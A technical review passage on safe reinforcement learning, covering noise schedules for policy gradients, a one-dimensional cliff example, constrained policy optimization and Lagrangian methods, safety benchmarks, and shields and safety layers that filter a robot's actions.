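Montenegro and colleagues present their choice of σ as proof that an agent can reach the best deterministic policy, not as a practical recipe. That choice makes σ very small from the first episode, when the agent has the most to learn.

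### Lowering the noise in phases

In practice, engineers often start with a large σ and reduce it. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, proved that an agent can reach the best deterministic policy this way. Their algorithm, Phased Exploration Schedule (PES), divides training into phases numbered p = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Within a phase, the agent runs an ordinary policy gradient method with a fixed noise level

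σ_p = σ_max(p + 1)^(−y)

The exponent y sets how fast the noise falls. With σ_max = 1 and y = 1, σ is 1 in the first phase, then 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, and it reaches 0.04 in the 25th phase (p = 24). With y = 0.5, σ doesn't reach 0.04 until the 625th phase.

The proof requires each phase to end with a policy that is a good starting point for the next. Changing σ by some amount changes the expected return by at most L√d times that amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal at one noise level is still fairly good at the next. This bound requires the noise to keep its shape as it shrinks, as Gaussian noise does. If the shape changes abruptly at some value of σ, the return can jump there.

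PES continues until σ reaches ε. The deployed policy then falls short of the best deterministic policy by at most a constant multiple of ε, plus β. This takes on the order of ε⁻⁵ episodes, the same as for an agent that uses a tiny σ throughout. The proof shows that a schedule can reach the same goal, but not that starting with more noise makes learning faster. If the method used in each phase also takes curvature into account, the number of episodes drops to order ε⁻⁴.

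PES uses a different noise level σ in each phase of training, so no single lower bound lasts throughout, but each level keeps the smoothness constant finite during its phase. The agent can take longer steps while σ is large, which avoids one of Papini and colleagues' objections. However, the schedule doesn't depend on the agent's progress. If a phase is too short for the agent to find a good policy, σ falls anyway, and the agent may get stuck.

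### Learning σ above a minimum

Montenegro and colleagues' 2025 paper also analyses agents that learn σ together with the other policy parameters, a practice it calls Stochasticity-Learning Policy Gradient (SL-PG). In the analysis, the agent adjusts a number ξ by gradient ascent, and a smooth function turns ξ into a σ between σ_min and σ_max.

The number of episodes needed is of order ε⁻³σ_min⁻². Lowering σ_min tenfold multiplies it by 100, and at σ_min = 0 there is no finite guarantee. This is a clear theoretical reason for a lower bound. But the guarantee covers only reaching the best stochastic policy in the permitted range, and it requires stronger assumptions than PES.

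To extend it to the best deterministic policy, the designer would have to assume that every nearly optimal noisy policy has a σ of order ε or less, and then set σ_min = ε. This would again take on the order of ε⁻⁵ episodes. Without such an assumption, how σ behaves in SL-PG is an open problem.

There has been more progress on the narrower class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Data-Driven Exploration for a Class of Continuous-Time Indefinite Linear–Quadratic Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2025) proves that a learned noise level converges in this setting. Earlier work on these problems used a preset schedule that fell steadily to zero, which is easier to analyse but does not adapt to the data. The learned version requires carefully chosen learning rates.

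### Swimmer and Reacher

Montenegro and colleagues compared PES and SL-PG on simulated robots, with five runs per method. They tried two versions of PES. One had 25 phases of 200 updates each, as the theory prescribes. The other lowered σ after every update, which is closer to common practice but lies outside the proof. On Swimmer, σ started at 1 and ended at 0.04 with long phases and at 0.014 with continuous lowering. The average returns after switching off the noise were:

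| Task and type of noise | PES, long phases | PES, continuous | SL-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, parameter noise | 61.1 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Swimmer, action noise | 28.9 | 29.2 | 49.8 |
| Reacher, parameter noise | −11.5 | −8.7 | −102.9 |
| Reacher, action noise | −7.4 | −9.7 | −6.8 |

With parameter noise, all three methods did about equally well on Swimmer. With action noise, PES got stuck in poor solutions, and SL-PG scored about 20 points higher. Montenegro and colleagues attribute this to SL-PG's ability to adapt σ when a fixed schedule would leave the agent stuck. The standard deviations were 9 to 13 points, so SL-PG's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

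With parameter noise, SL-PG failed badly on Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. Its final σ was about 12 times that of PES with long phases and 35 times that of continuous PES. Switching off the noise raised the return by 187 points, but the deployed policy was still far worse than either PES policy. Good deployment results may depend on the agent happening to reach a low σ, which SL-PG can't ensure.

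Reacher also shows why σ isn't comparable between parameter noise and action noise. Training returns fell to tens of thousands below zero with parameter noise, but only to about −30 with action noise. Changing one parameter affects every action in an episode, and the effect is multiplied by whatever the robot observes.

On a third task, balancing a pendulum, every method with changing noise reached or came close to the maximum return of 200. With action noise, training was faster with a low fixed σ than with any of these methods, but this required finding the value by hand. Another pendulum test varied the exponent y over 25 phases. The slowest schedule, with y = 0.1, gave the worst final return, but it also ended with σ at 0.72 rather than 0.04, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the schedule's pace from that of the noise left at the end.

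These experiments provide little evidence about σ_min, because SL-PG used σ = e^ξ with the minimum set to zero and so ran without the lower bound that its guarantee requires. The researchers also did not count accidents. Swimmer and Reacher have no hazards such as a ledge to fall off, and a high return on these tasks doesn't show that the agent would be safe elsewhere.

### A cliff in one dimension

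The theorems require L to be finite, but a sudden drop in reward makes it infinite. Suppose an agent chooses a single number a. The reward is a when a ≤ 1 and −99 when a > 1. The best deterministic action is a = 1, right at the edge of the drop.

With Gaussian noise, the best mean μ is lower. Let z = (1 − μ)/σ be its distance from the edge in standard deviations. Moving the mean up slightly gains Φ(z) per unit, since the actions that stay on safe ground earn more. It costs 100φ(z)/σ per unit, because more actions go over the edge and each one loses 100 points. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

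| σ | Best mean | Average return with noise | Falls per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.72 | −2.05 | 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 0.654 | 0.627 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 0.959 | 0.957 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 2 |

With σ = 0.1, the best mean is about 0.65, and the agent still falls about once in 3,700 actions. More training doesn't reduce this rate, so an agent with σ_min = 0.1 will keep falling this often for as long as the noise stays on.

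Lowering σ to 0.01 makes falls only about twelve times rarer, because the agent moves its mean closer to the edge to earn more reward. If the mean stayed at 0.65, the edge would be 35 standard deviations away and the agent would almost never fall. Keeping the risk of a fall to 1% over a million actions with σ = 0.1 would require a mean no higher than 0.44. An agent that maximises expected return would choose that mean only if the penalty for a fall were about 1.7 million points instead of 100.

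Under a schedule like PES, most accidents happen early. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each of 25 phases, with σ falling from 1 to 0.04, and always has the best mean for its current noise. It would fall about 11 times, more than half of them in the first three phases. With σ fixed at 0.04, it would fall only two or three times.

That comparison assumes the agent starts with the best mean, which it would not know. If its mean starts at 1.2, beyond the edge, then at σ = 0.04 only about one action in 3.5 million is safe, so the agent falls nearly every time and has almost no safe actions to learn from. At σ = 0.5, about a third of its actions are safe, and the gradient is strong enough to bring the mean back. Noise is most useful when the starting policy is bad, so a designer with a safe starting policy has much less reason to begin with a large σ.

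### What the theorems say about catastrophes

At the edge, the noisy return doesn't approach the deterministic return as σ shrinks. A deterministic agent with its mean at exactly 1 earns 1 point. With any Gaussian noise, however small, half of its actions go over the edge, and its average return is about −49. The theorem that bounds the difference between the noisy and deterministic returns by L√d·σ doesn't apply here.

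Replacing the cliff with a steep slope makes L finite, but the resulting bound is very loose. If the reward drops from 1 to −99 over a distance of 0.01, L is 10,000. At σ = 0.1, the bound on the deployed loss is then 2,000 points, although the best and worst rewards near the edge differ by only 100 and the actual loss is about 0.35. For the original cliff, the loss is roughly σ√(2 ln(40/σ)) when σ is small. It therefore shrinks with the noise, but this result comes from a calculation for that particular cliff, not from the general theorem.

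Gradient domination also fails. The reward is flat beyond the edge, so the deterministic objective has zero gradient there despite being 100 points below its best value. The assumption can therefore hold only if β is at least 100. An agent that falls on every action would still satisfy a guarantee of ending within ε + 100 points of the best return.

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems concern the expected return of the final policy. They do not limit harm during learning, and the agent is exposed to danger throughout the required episodes, which number on the order of ε⁻⁵. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* extends the approach to problems with explicit cost limits, but it also focuses on the policy used after the noise is turned off.

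The noise in training can still make the deployed policy safer. An agent trained at σ = 0.1 stops 0.35 units from the cliff, for much the same reason that SARSA takes the longer path, and it keeps this margin when the noise is turned off. An agent trained at σ = 0.01 keeps a margin of only 0.04. If a joint wears out after deployment and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each action, the agent with the smaller margin falls on about 2% of its actions, while the other practically never falls. Training with more noise lowers the return, which is purely a loss in the theorems, but it can also protect the agent against later errors like this one. More smoothing takes the agent's objective further from the original problem, as Wang and colleagues point out, but that may be desirable near a cliff.

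### Deterministic policy gradients

Another approach is to train a deterministic policy directly, so that there is no policy variance to bound. The deterministic policy gradient, which Silver and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which DDPG and TD3 use, relies on an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇μ(s) · ∂Q(s, a)/∂a ], with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s)

The expectation is over the states the policy visits, up to a constant factor. If Q slopes upwards at the current action, the agent increases that action. The formula doesn't divide by σ², so removing the policy's noise doesn't by itself make the estimate erratic.

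Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, proved that the deterministic policy gradient is the limit of the stochastic policy gradient as the policy's noise σ approaches zero. This extends a result by Silver and colleagues to systems that run in continuous time. The proof requires smooth dynamics and rewards, and it applies to the true gradients, not to estimates of them. The usual estimate of a stochastic policy's gradient can still become useless as σ approaches zero, even though the true gradient converges.

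The agent must still learn the slope of Q from experience. If it always takes the action μ(s), its data contain no direct evidence about what slightly different actions would earn. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) describes the usual solution of collecting data with a separate, stochastic "behaviour policy" while improving a deterministic one. Cheng and colleagues do the same by adding independent Gaussian noise to the actions. In their experiments, the method learned faster and more stably than methods with stochastic policies, across a range of time steps and environmental noise levels.

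When the two policies are separate, the noise in the data no longer sets the scale of the policy gradient, and the agent can reuse data from earlier policies. But the robot still carries out the noisy actions, so the upper limit on σ near a ledge is unchanged. A lower limit also remains in practice, because with too little noise the agent can't estimate how Q changes with the action.

Training without any noise is possible in theory. According to Montenegro and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues proved in 2022 that fully deterministic training converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes that the policy explores enough by itself, which is a very demanding condition when its actions contain no randomness. Even without policy noise, noise in the environment can still make training unstable. Cheng and colleagues show that, in a noisy environment, a common way of training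 the value estimate from one time step to the next has a variance that doubles each time the step is halved. They avoid this by training over a longer, fixed stretch of time.

They also point out that the agent needs to explore only near its current action, because the formula uses only the local slope of Q. This makes learning more efficient, but it is dangerous near a cliff. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of the reward is +1 all the way to the edge. An agent that follows the exact slope from 0.98 with a step of 0.05 lands at 1.03, where every action earns −99 and the slope is zero, so it stays there. A Gaussian policy with σ = 0.1 and a mean of 0.98 would have a gradient of about −390, which pushes it back from the edge, but it gets that gradient from the 42% of its actions that go over the edge.

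## What do limits on expected cost guarantee during training?

With σ = 0.1, the cliff agent from the last section would keep a safe distance only if the penalty for a fall were about 1.7 million points. Few designers would guess that number in advance. They can more easily decide how many falls are tolerable, and a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets them set that limit directly.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the agent's task in terms of J_C(π), the expected discounted sum of the costs under policy π, and the limit d:

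maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Each kind of cost has its own limit. J_C is the cost of the policy the agent actually follows, so falls caused by exploration noise count towards it.

Even if every policy an agent uses in training satisfies a limit of 0.01 expected falls per episode, the agent may fall about 100 times over 10,000 episodes. Most methods give a weaker guarantee, because they satisfy the limit only once training has converged.

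### Learning the price of a fall

The standard approach turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets the agent learn its size. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the number of points of reward that L deducts for each unit of cost. A primal-dual method changes the policy (the primal variable) to raise L and changes λ (the dual variable) to lower L.

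Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out one round of training. Suppose the limit is 0.1 falls per episode and λ is 20. The walking robot first runs 100 episodes with its current policy and falls in 16 of them, so it estimates J_C at 0.16. It then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

With K = 50, λ rises from 20 to 23. Finally, the robot moves its policy parameters in the direction

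(∇J − λ∇J_C) / (1 + λ)

and starts the next round. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from causing huge steps. At λ = 20, a longer stride that earns 2 more points per episode but causes 0.1 more falls just breaks even. At λ = 23 it loses 0.3 points, so the update favours the shorter stride.

Learning the size of the cost penalty during training avoids having to choose a fixed value, and results can be sensitive to that choice. Achiam and colleagues used a fixed penalty to train a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

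### Why costs overshoot

The multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened. When the robot discovers how to run, its fall rate jumps, but λ still reflects the old, slow gait. The robot keeps breaking the limit until λ has risen enough to deter falls. λ keeps rising while the cost is above d, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The robot is then overcautious and its cost drops below d, so λ gradually decreases and falls become frequent again.

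Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or a slow recovery from overshoot, in most of the simulated tasks they tried. They also note that proofs of convergence rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so the agent may use many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

Their remedy comes from control engineering, where a rule that adds up past errors is called integral control. They add a proportional term and a derivative term to make a PID controller:

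λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

I is the running total of past violations and cannot go below zero. The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and stops when the cost returns to it. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even below the limit. If the limit is 0.1 and the fall rate rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the ordinary rule lowers λ, while a large enough derivative gain K_D raises it.

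In tests on four tasks, with four runs per setting, adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training across a wide range of K_I. A large K_I alone also stopped the oscillations, but it made λ swing between extremes and lowered returns. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks. But the controller can respond only after some cost has occurred, so it can't prevent a first accident.

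### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, doesn't wait for a multiplier to catch up. It works out the price of cost afresh at every update and considers only policies close to the current one, π_k. Using episodes from π_k, it predicts the reward and cost of each nearby policy π. It then chooses the one with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

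J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage, the extra cost of taking action a in state s instead of acting as π_k would. The average is over the states that π_k visited and the actions that the new policy takes in them. This prediction is accurate only if the two policies visit similar states, so CPO limits the distance between the policies.

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The policies within δ of π_k form the trust region. For two Gaussian policies with the same σ and means that differ by Δ, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), so with δ = 0.01 the mean can move by about 0.14σ. The trust region shrinks as the noise does, which gives some protection against the large updates that low noise can cause. But δ limits an average over states. In a state that accounts for 1% of visits, the mean could move by 1.4σ if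 the policy stayed the same in every other state.

Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 1,400ε_C. If the cost of a step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is below about 0.07. They also derive an update that respects d exactly, but its steps would be too small in practice.

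The practical algorithm makes further approximations, so it can still produce an unsafe policy. When no update within the trust region can meet the limit, CPO takes a step solely to reduce cost. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by adding to the cost the predicted probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its algorithm, CPO, with a primal-dual method on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task. The primal-dual method usually met the limit in the end, but its cost spiked when the four-legged robot learned to run. Starting the primal-dual method's multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but greatly reduced its reward.

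According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), CPO tends to oscillate around the limit with high overshoot, because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. The paper proposes C-TRPO, which builds the trust region entirely inside the set of safe policies, so updates tend to run along the boundary instead of straight at it. An estimation error can still carry the agent across the boundary. According to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO then switches to a recovery step that only reduces cost, as CPO does.

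### Why the best policy may be random

Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. A risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.3. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best policy takes it with probability 0.3. A deterministic policy that always takes the risky action exceeds the limit, so the best deterministic policy always takes the safe action and gets no reward.

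No value of the multiplier λ makes a deterministic agent behave like the best policy. The risky action is always worth taking when λ is below 1 and never worth taking when λ is above 1. A primal-dual agent that always picks the better action will therefore switch back and forth. λ rises by 0.7K in each round when the agent takes the risk and falls by 0.3K in each round when it doesn't, so it takes the risk in 30% of rounds. Its average cost over training meets the limit, but its policy breaks the limit in those rounds. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* reviews several proofs that cover only an average of this kind. A stronger "last-iterate" guarantee applies to the policy the agent has at the end of training.

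Cost limits require little randomness. Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on CMDPs shows that, with finitely many states and actions and K cost limits, some optimal policy needs at most K randomisations. A state where the policy mixes two actions counts as one randomisation, and a state where it mixes three counts as two. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs to mix two actions in at most one state.

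The result follows from writing the problem as a linear programme. The unknowns x(s, a) are the expected discounted numbers of times the agent takes action a in state s. The programme has one equation for each state, because the agent has to arrive in a state as often as it acts there, and one inequality for each limit. With S states and K limits, a corner solution has at most S + K positive unknowns. Every state the agent visits accounts for at least one of them, which leaves at most K for extra actions.

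A Gaussian policy, by contrast, randomises in every state. Almost all of its noise is there to help the agent learn, and the limit gives no reason to keep it afterwards. Requiring a deterministic policy may also reduce reward only slightly when an episode contains many choices. If the agent faces ten such choices in ten distinct states and may incur a total cost of 3, it can take the risky action in three states and the safe action in the other seven.

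### When the cost is a catastrophe

Taking the risk 30% of the time is sensible if one unit of cost is a scratched bumper, but if it is a death, the same policy kills someone in about 300 of every 1,000 episodes. Removing the randomness would not help by itself, since a policy that always takes an action with a 30% chance of killing someone has the same expected cost.

Wherever risk earns reward, the best policy under an expected-cost limit takes as much risk as the limit allows. CPO did this in the simpler tasks, where its cost tracked the limit almost exactly. A designer can reduce the risk by choosing a limit smaller than 0.3, but can't always eliminate it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car among unpredictable pedestrians.

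A very small limit is also hard to enforce. To keep the risk of any catastrophe to 1% over 10,000 training episodes, d would have to be one in a million. A run of 1,000 episodes without an accident shows only, with 95% confidence, that the agent's accident rate is below about 0.3%. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million accident-free episodes. During such a run, λ slowly falls because there are no accidents to raise it.

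**Conditional value-at-risk** (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. In the example with one choice, the CVaR at 5% is p/0.05 when p is at most 5%, and 1 above that. Limiting it to 0.3 allows the agent to take the risk 1.5% of the time, compared with 30% under the same limit on expected cost. That is still 15 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. CVaR also takes more data to estimate, since the worst 5% of 100 episodes is only five episodes. *TRC* (2023) applies a trust region to CVaR, and *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a primal-dual method that can include risk-based limits.

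State-wise constraints apply a limit to every step, so the agent can't offset a dangerous action with safe ones elsewhere. A per-step limit of 0.3 rules out the risky action. An unclipped Gaussian policy can't satisfy such a limit with certainty if any action is forbidden, so something has to correct its actions before the robot carries them out.

Almost-sure constraints require the total cost of practically every episode to stay within the limit. An expected-cost limit of 25 allows an agent to alternate between episodes that cost 0 and episodes that cost 50, but an almost-sure limit of 25 forbids the episodes that cost 50. Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) adds the unused part of the budget to the state that the agent observes, so an agent that has used 20 units can act more carefully with the remaining 5. This is useful when harm accumulates, as with wear on a joint, but it gives no warning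 before a single accident that uses up the whole budget.

Log-barrier methods keep the expected-cost limit but try to stay within it throughout training. They add a term to the objective that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches d:

J(π) + t·log(d − J_C(π))

In the example, the agent maximises p + t·log(0.3 − p), which gives p = 0.3 − t. With t = 0.05, it takes the risk 25% of the time, giving up some reward to keep a margin below the 30% limit. Stooke and colleagues point out that these methods need tuning and usually assume that the agent starts with a safe policy, an assumption that may fail when the initial policy is random or the cost estimates are noisy. At p = 0.25, about 15% of batches of 100 episodes would contain 30 or more costly ones. The estimated cost would then be at or above the limit, where the logarithm is undefined, even though the policy's true expected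 cost is below the limit.

Log barriers therefore help with violations during training, but the objection to averages still applies because the agent still takes the risk in a quarter of its episodes. Per-step and almost-sure limits avoid this problem, but the agent has to know which actions are costly before it can obey the limits.

### Training under a limit and then removing the noise

An agent can also train with noise under a cost limit and then switch the noise off, as in the unconstrained methods of the last section. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* introduces C-PG, a primal-dual algorithm for this that works with either action noise or parameter noise. C-PG minimises cost, so the roles are reversed, with the policy lowering the Lagrangian and the multiplier λ raising it. The algorithm subtracts (ω/2)λ² from the Lagrangian,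 which damps λ and makes a last-iterate guarantee possible.

The damping also shifts the limit. λ now settles where J_C = d + ωλ, so the final policy exceeds the limit by ωλ whenever λ is positive. If λ settles at 23 and ω is 0.0001, the excess is 0.0023 falls per episode. With ω = 0.01 it is 0.23, more than twice the robot's original limit of 0.1. The designer can compensate by setting a stricter limit. For the cliff, λ could not reach 1.7 million at ω = 0.0001, because even an agent that fell on every action could raise it to only 10,000.

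The last section's bound on returns also applies to costs. Switching off action noise changes each expected cost by at most L√d_A·σ, where L now limits how fast the cost changes with the actions. The designer can therefore guarantee that the deterministic policy stays within a cost limit by lowering the limit used in training by that amount. For a one-dimensional action with σ = 0.01 and L = 110, as in the last section's example, the training limit has to be 1.1 lower, when the total cost can be at most 10.

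The condition on L excludes sudden accidents, and without it the deployed policy can be far more dangerous than the noisy one. Suppose a robot walks towards a pole 10 centimetres wide, with noise of σ = 50 centimetres in its sideways position and a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode. If its mean path leads straight into the pole, the noise makes it miss 92% of the time. This 8% collision rate is within the limit, so λ can fall to zero and nothing pushes the mean path away from the pole. Without the noise, the robot hits the pole every time.

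C-PG also needs many episodes. Under the weak form of gradient domination used in the last section, the number is of order ε⁻⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors, when σ and ω both shrink in proportion to the target error ε. Halving ε then takes 256 times as many episodes. Even so, part of the bound on the deployed policy's error depends on σ/ω, which stays constant as ε shrinks. An earlier method that trains a deterministic policy directly needs on the order of ε⁻¹⁸ episodes and relies on the environment for randomness.

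The deployment experiments used versions of the simulated robots Swimmer and Hopper, with a cost limit of 50, five noise variances from 0.01 to 1, and five runs per setting. As the variance grew, the noisy policy and its deterministic version differed more in cost, with both action noise and parameter noise. They also differed more in return with action noise, but with parameter noise this happened only where the robot had learned a useful policy. The deterministic policy achieved its best return within the cost limit at some intermediate variance. Training was steadier with parameter noise, but too much of it hindered learning.

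In a separate control problem with linear dynamics, switching off action noise lowered the cost enough for the deterministic policies to meet the limit consistently. But the cost was quadratic in the action, so noise could only increase it. On Swimmer and Hopper, the cost measured how far each command went outside its permitted range. With σ = 1, noise alone puts a joint's command outside that range 32% of the time when the mean command is zero. None of these tasks has anything like the pole, so they don't test the case in which removing the noise is most dangerous.

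### Safety Gym and its successors

OpenAI researchers released Safety Gym in 2019 as a common set of tests for the field. Simulated robots, from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, move towards goals across a floor scattered with hazards. Touching a hazard adds cost but usually doesn't stop the robot. Stooke and colleagues recount that, in the original comparison, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, despite CPO's theoretical advantage.

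Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, appeared in 2023. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists the violations in its tasks, including touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. None of these is catastrophic in the simulator, where the robot can commit them thousands of times. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) says that both benchmarks were designed to test whether an agent can learn its task without sacrificing safety during training, yet many headline results describe only the trained policy.

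*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has some of the best final results. Its method, JointSAC, had an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode across 11 environments, with 1,500 test episodes per environment from five training runs. The cost limit was zero, and the older methods in the comparison met it inconsistently. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents trained with per-step survival constraints on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. These agents committed far fewer violations than an unconstrained agent, but a survival constraint can't always reproduce a budget on total cost.

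CRAX, a faster benchmark partly based on Safety-Gymnasium, reports final cost and training violations separately. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs for each combination. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average final cost was below 25 per episode. A "win" means the highest reward among the safe methods. Over the 24 combinations of task and level, the final results were:

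| Method | How it handles cost | Safe at the end | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Learned multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | PID-controlled multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Remaining budget added to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

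The ordinary Lagrangian method was the most reliably safe but seldom earned the most reward. Sauté RL is designed to meet a stricter safety requirement than the other methods, yet it failed even the looser test of average cost on three quarters of the combinations.

Tomilin and colleagues measured training violations for four methods at the easiest level. They took the amount by which cost exceeded the limit, averaged it over the whole run, and divided it by the limit. P3O learned fastest on average, but it violated the limit most on all but one of the tasks where any of the four broke it. On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot must walk without exceeding a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself. PPOPID violated the limit less than PPOLag on every task where either did so, which supports Stooke and colleagues' case for PID control.

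All four methods met the limit on Humanoid Velocity by the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and it barely learned the task. On two other tasks, none of the four ever exceeded the limit, but neither did PPO, which ignores cost, so those tasks provide little evidence about the methods' safety.

These figures count only the cost above the limit. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, an agent that stayed exactly at the limit for all 500 million steps would have no recorded violations but would still incur 12.5 million units of cost. On Point Push, where a simple robot pushes a block past hazards, and Point Circle, where it circles inside a boundary, all four methods noticeably exceeded the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

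## How can a dangerous action be stopped before it is taken?

A safety filter tests each action the policy proposes before the robot carries it out, whereas a limit on expected cost only changes which policies an agent prefers. If an action looks dangerous, the robot carries out a safe one instead. The policy can then keep as much noise as learning needs. Even if that noise would often carry the robot over a ledge, a perfect filter would stop every such step.

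A filter that blocks dangerous actions needs a way to tell them from safe ones before the robot tries them. It can use an engineer's model, recorded data or a person watching, and the strength of the safety guarantee depends on the source.

### A shield built from a formal model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute their filter, which they call a shield, before learning starts. The engineer must supply a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. The engineer must also supply a coarse model of everything the environment might do, called an abstraction. This model has finitely many states and needs no probabilities or rewards.

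One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn to save energy without knowing how energy use depends on the water level.

The algorithm treats safety as a game. At each turn the environment can do anything the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the highest rate would add 6 litres and the outflow might be zero.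 A rule that covered only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the agent then couldn't close it in time.

A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions, from which an ε-greedy agent makes its random choices, while a shield placed after the agent replaces unsafe choices. In both cases the specification holds during and after training, for any learning algorithm and any amount of noise, as long as the environment matches the abstraction. For example, if the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres may flood the room. Any departure from the abstraction counts as a win for the agent in the game, so the shield provides no guarantee from then on.

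In a simulation of a car driving round a block, an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. A shield for the Atari submarine game Seaquest prevented all violations of its two rules, one of which was to surface before the oxygen ran out. But the Seaquest shield took its inputs directly from the simulator's internal state, whereas a robot would have to estimate them from its sensors.

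### The smallest correction

Writing a finite model is harder for a machine with continuous states and actions. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn a simple model from data instead. It predicts a safety signal c, such as a temperature or a position, one step ahead:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

A small neural network computes g(s), the sensitivity of the signal to each part of the action. The signal must not exceed a limit C. If the prediction does, a "safety layer" makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back to C:

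a* = a − λg(s), with λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s) · a − C) / ‖g(s)‖²)

Suppose the edge is at 1 and the robot is at 0.7. It proposes to move 0.5 units towards the edge and 0.4 along it. With g = (1, 0), the predicted position is 1.2, so λ is 0.2 and the robot moves only 0.3 towards the edge, but still 0.4 along it. The formula assumes that at most one limit needs correcting at a time.

Dalal and colleagues trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without hitting the boundaries. They then trained DDPG agents and checked for violations in an evaluation episode after each training episode. With the safety layer, they counted no violations in any of the ten runs per task. Agents that were instead penalised near the boundaries kept violating the limits, however wide the penalised zone was.

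The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 random episodes, which could also end in violations. On a real machine, the data would have to come from existing logs, or from runs in which a backup controller takes over at a cautious limit. The corrected action is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints only in the learned model, and nothing limits how much that model differs from the machine. Because the model predicts only one step ahead, the correction may come too late to stop an object with momentum. Dalal and colleagues allowed for this by starting the corrections some distance before the boundary.

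### Control barrier functions

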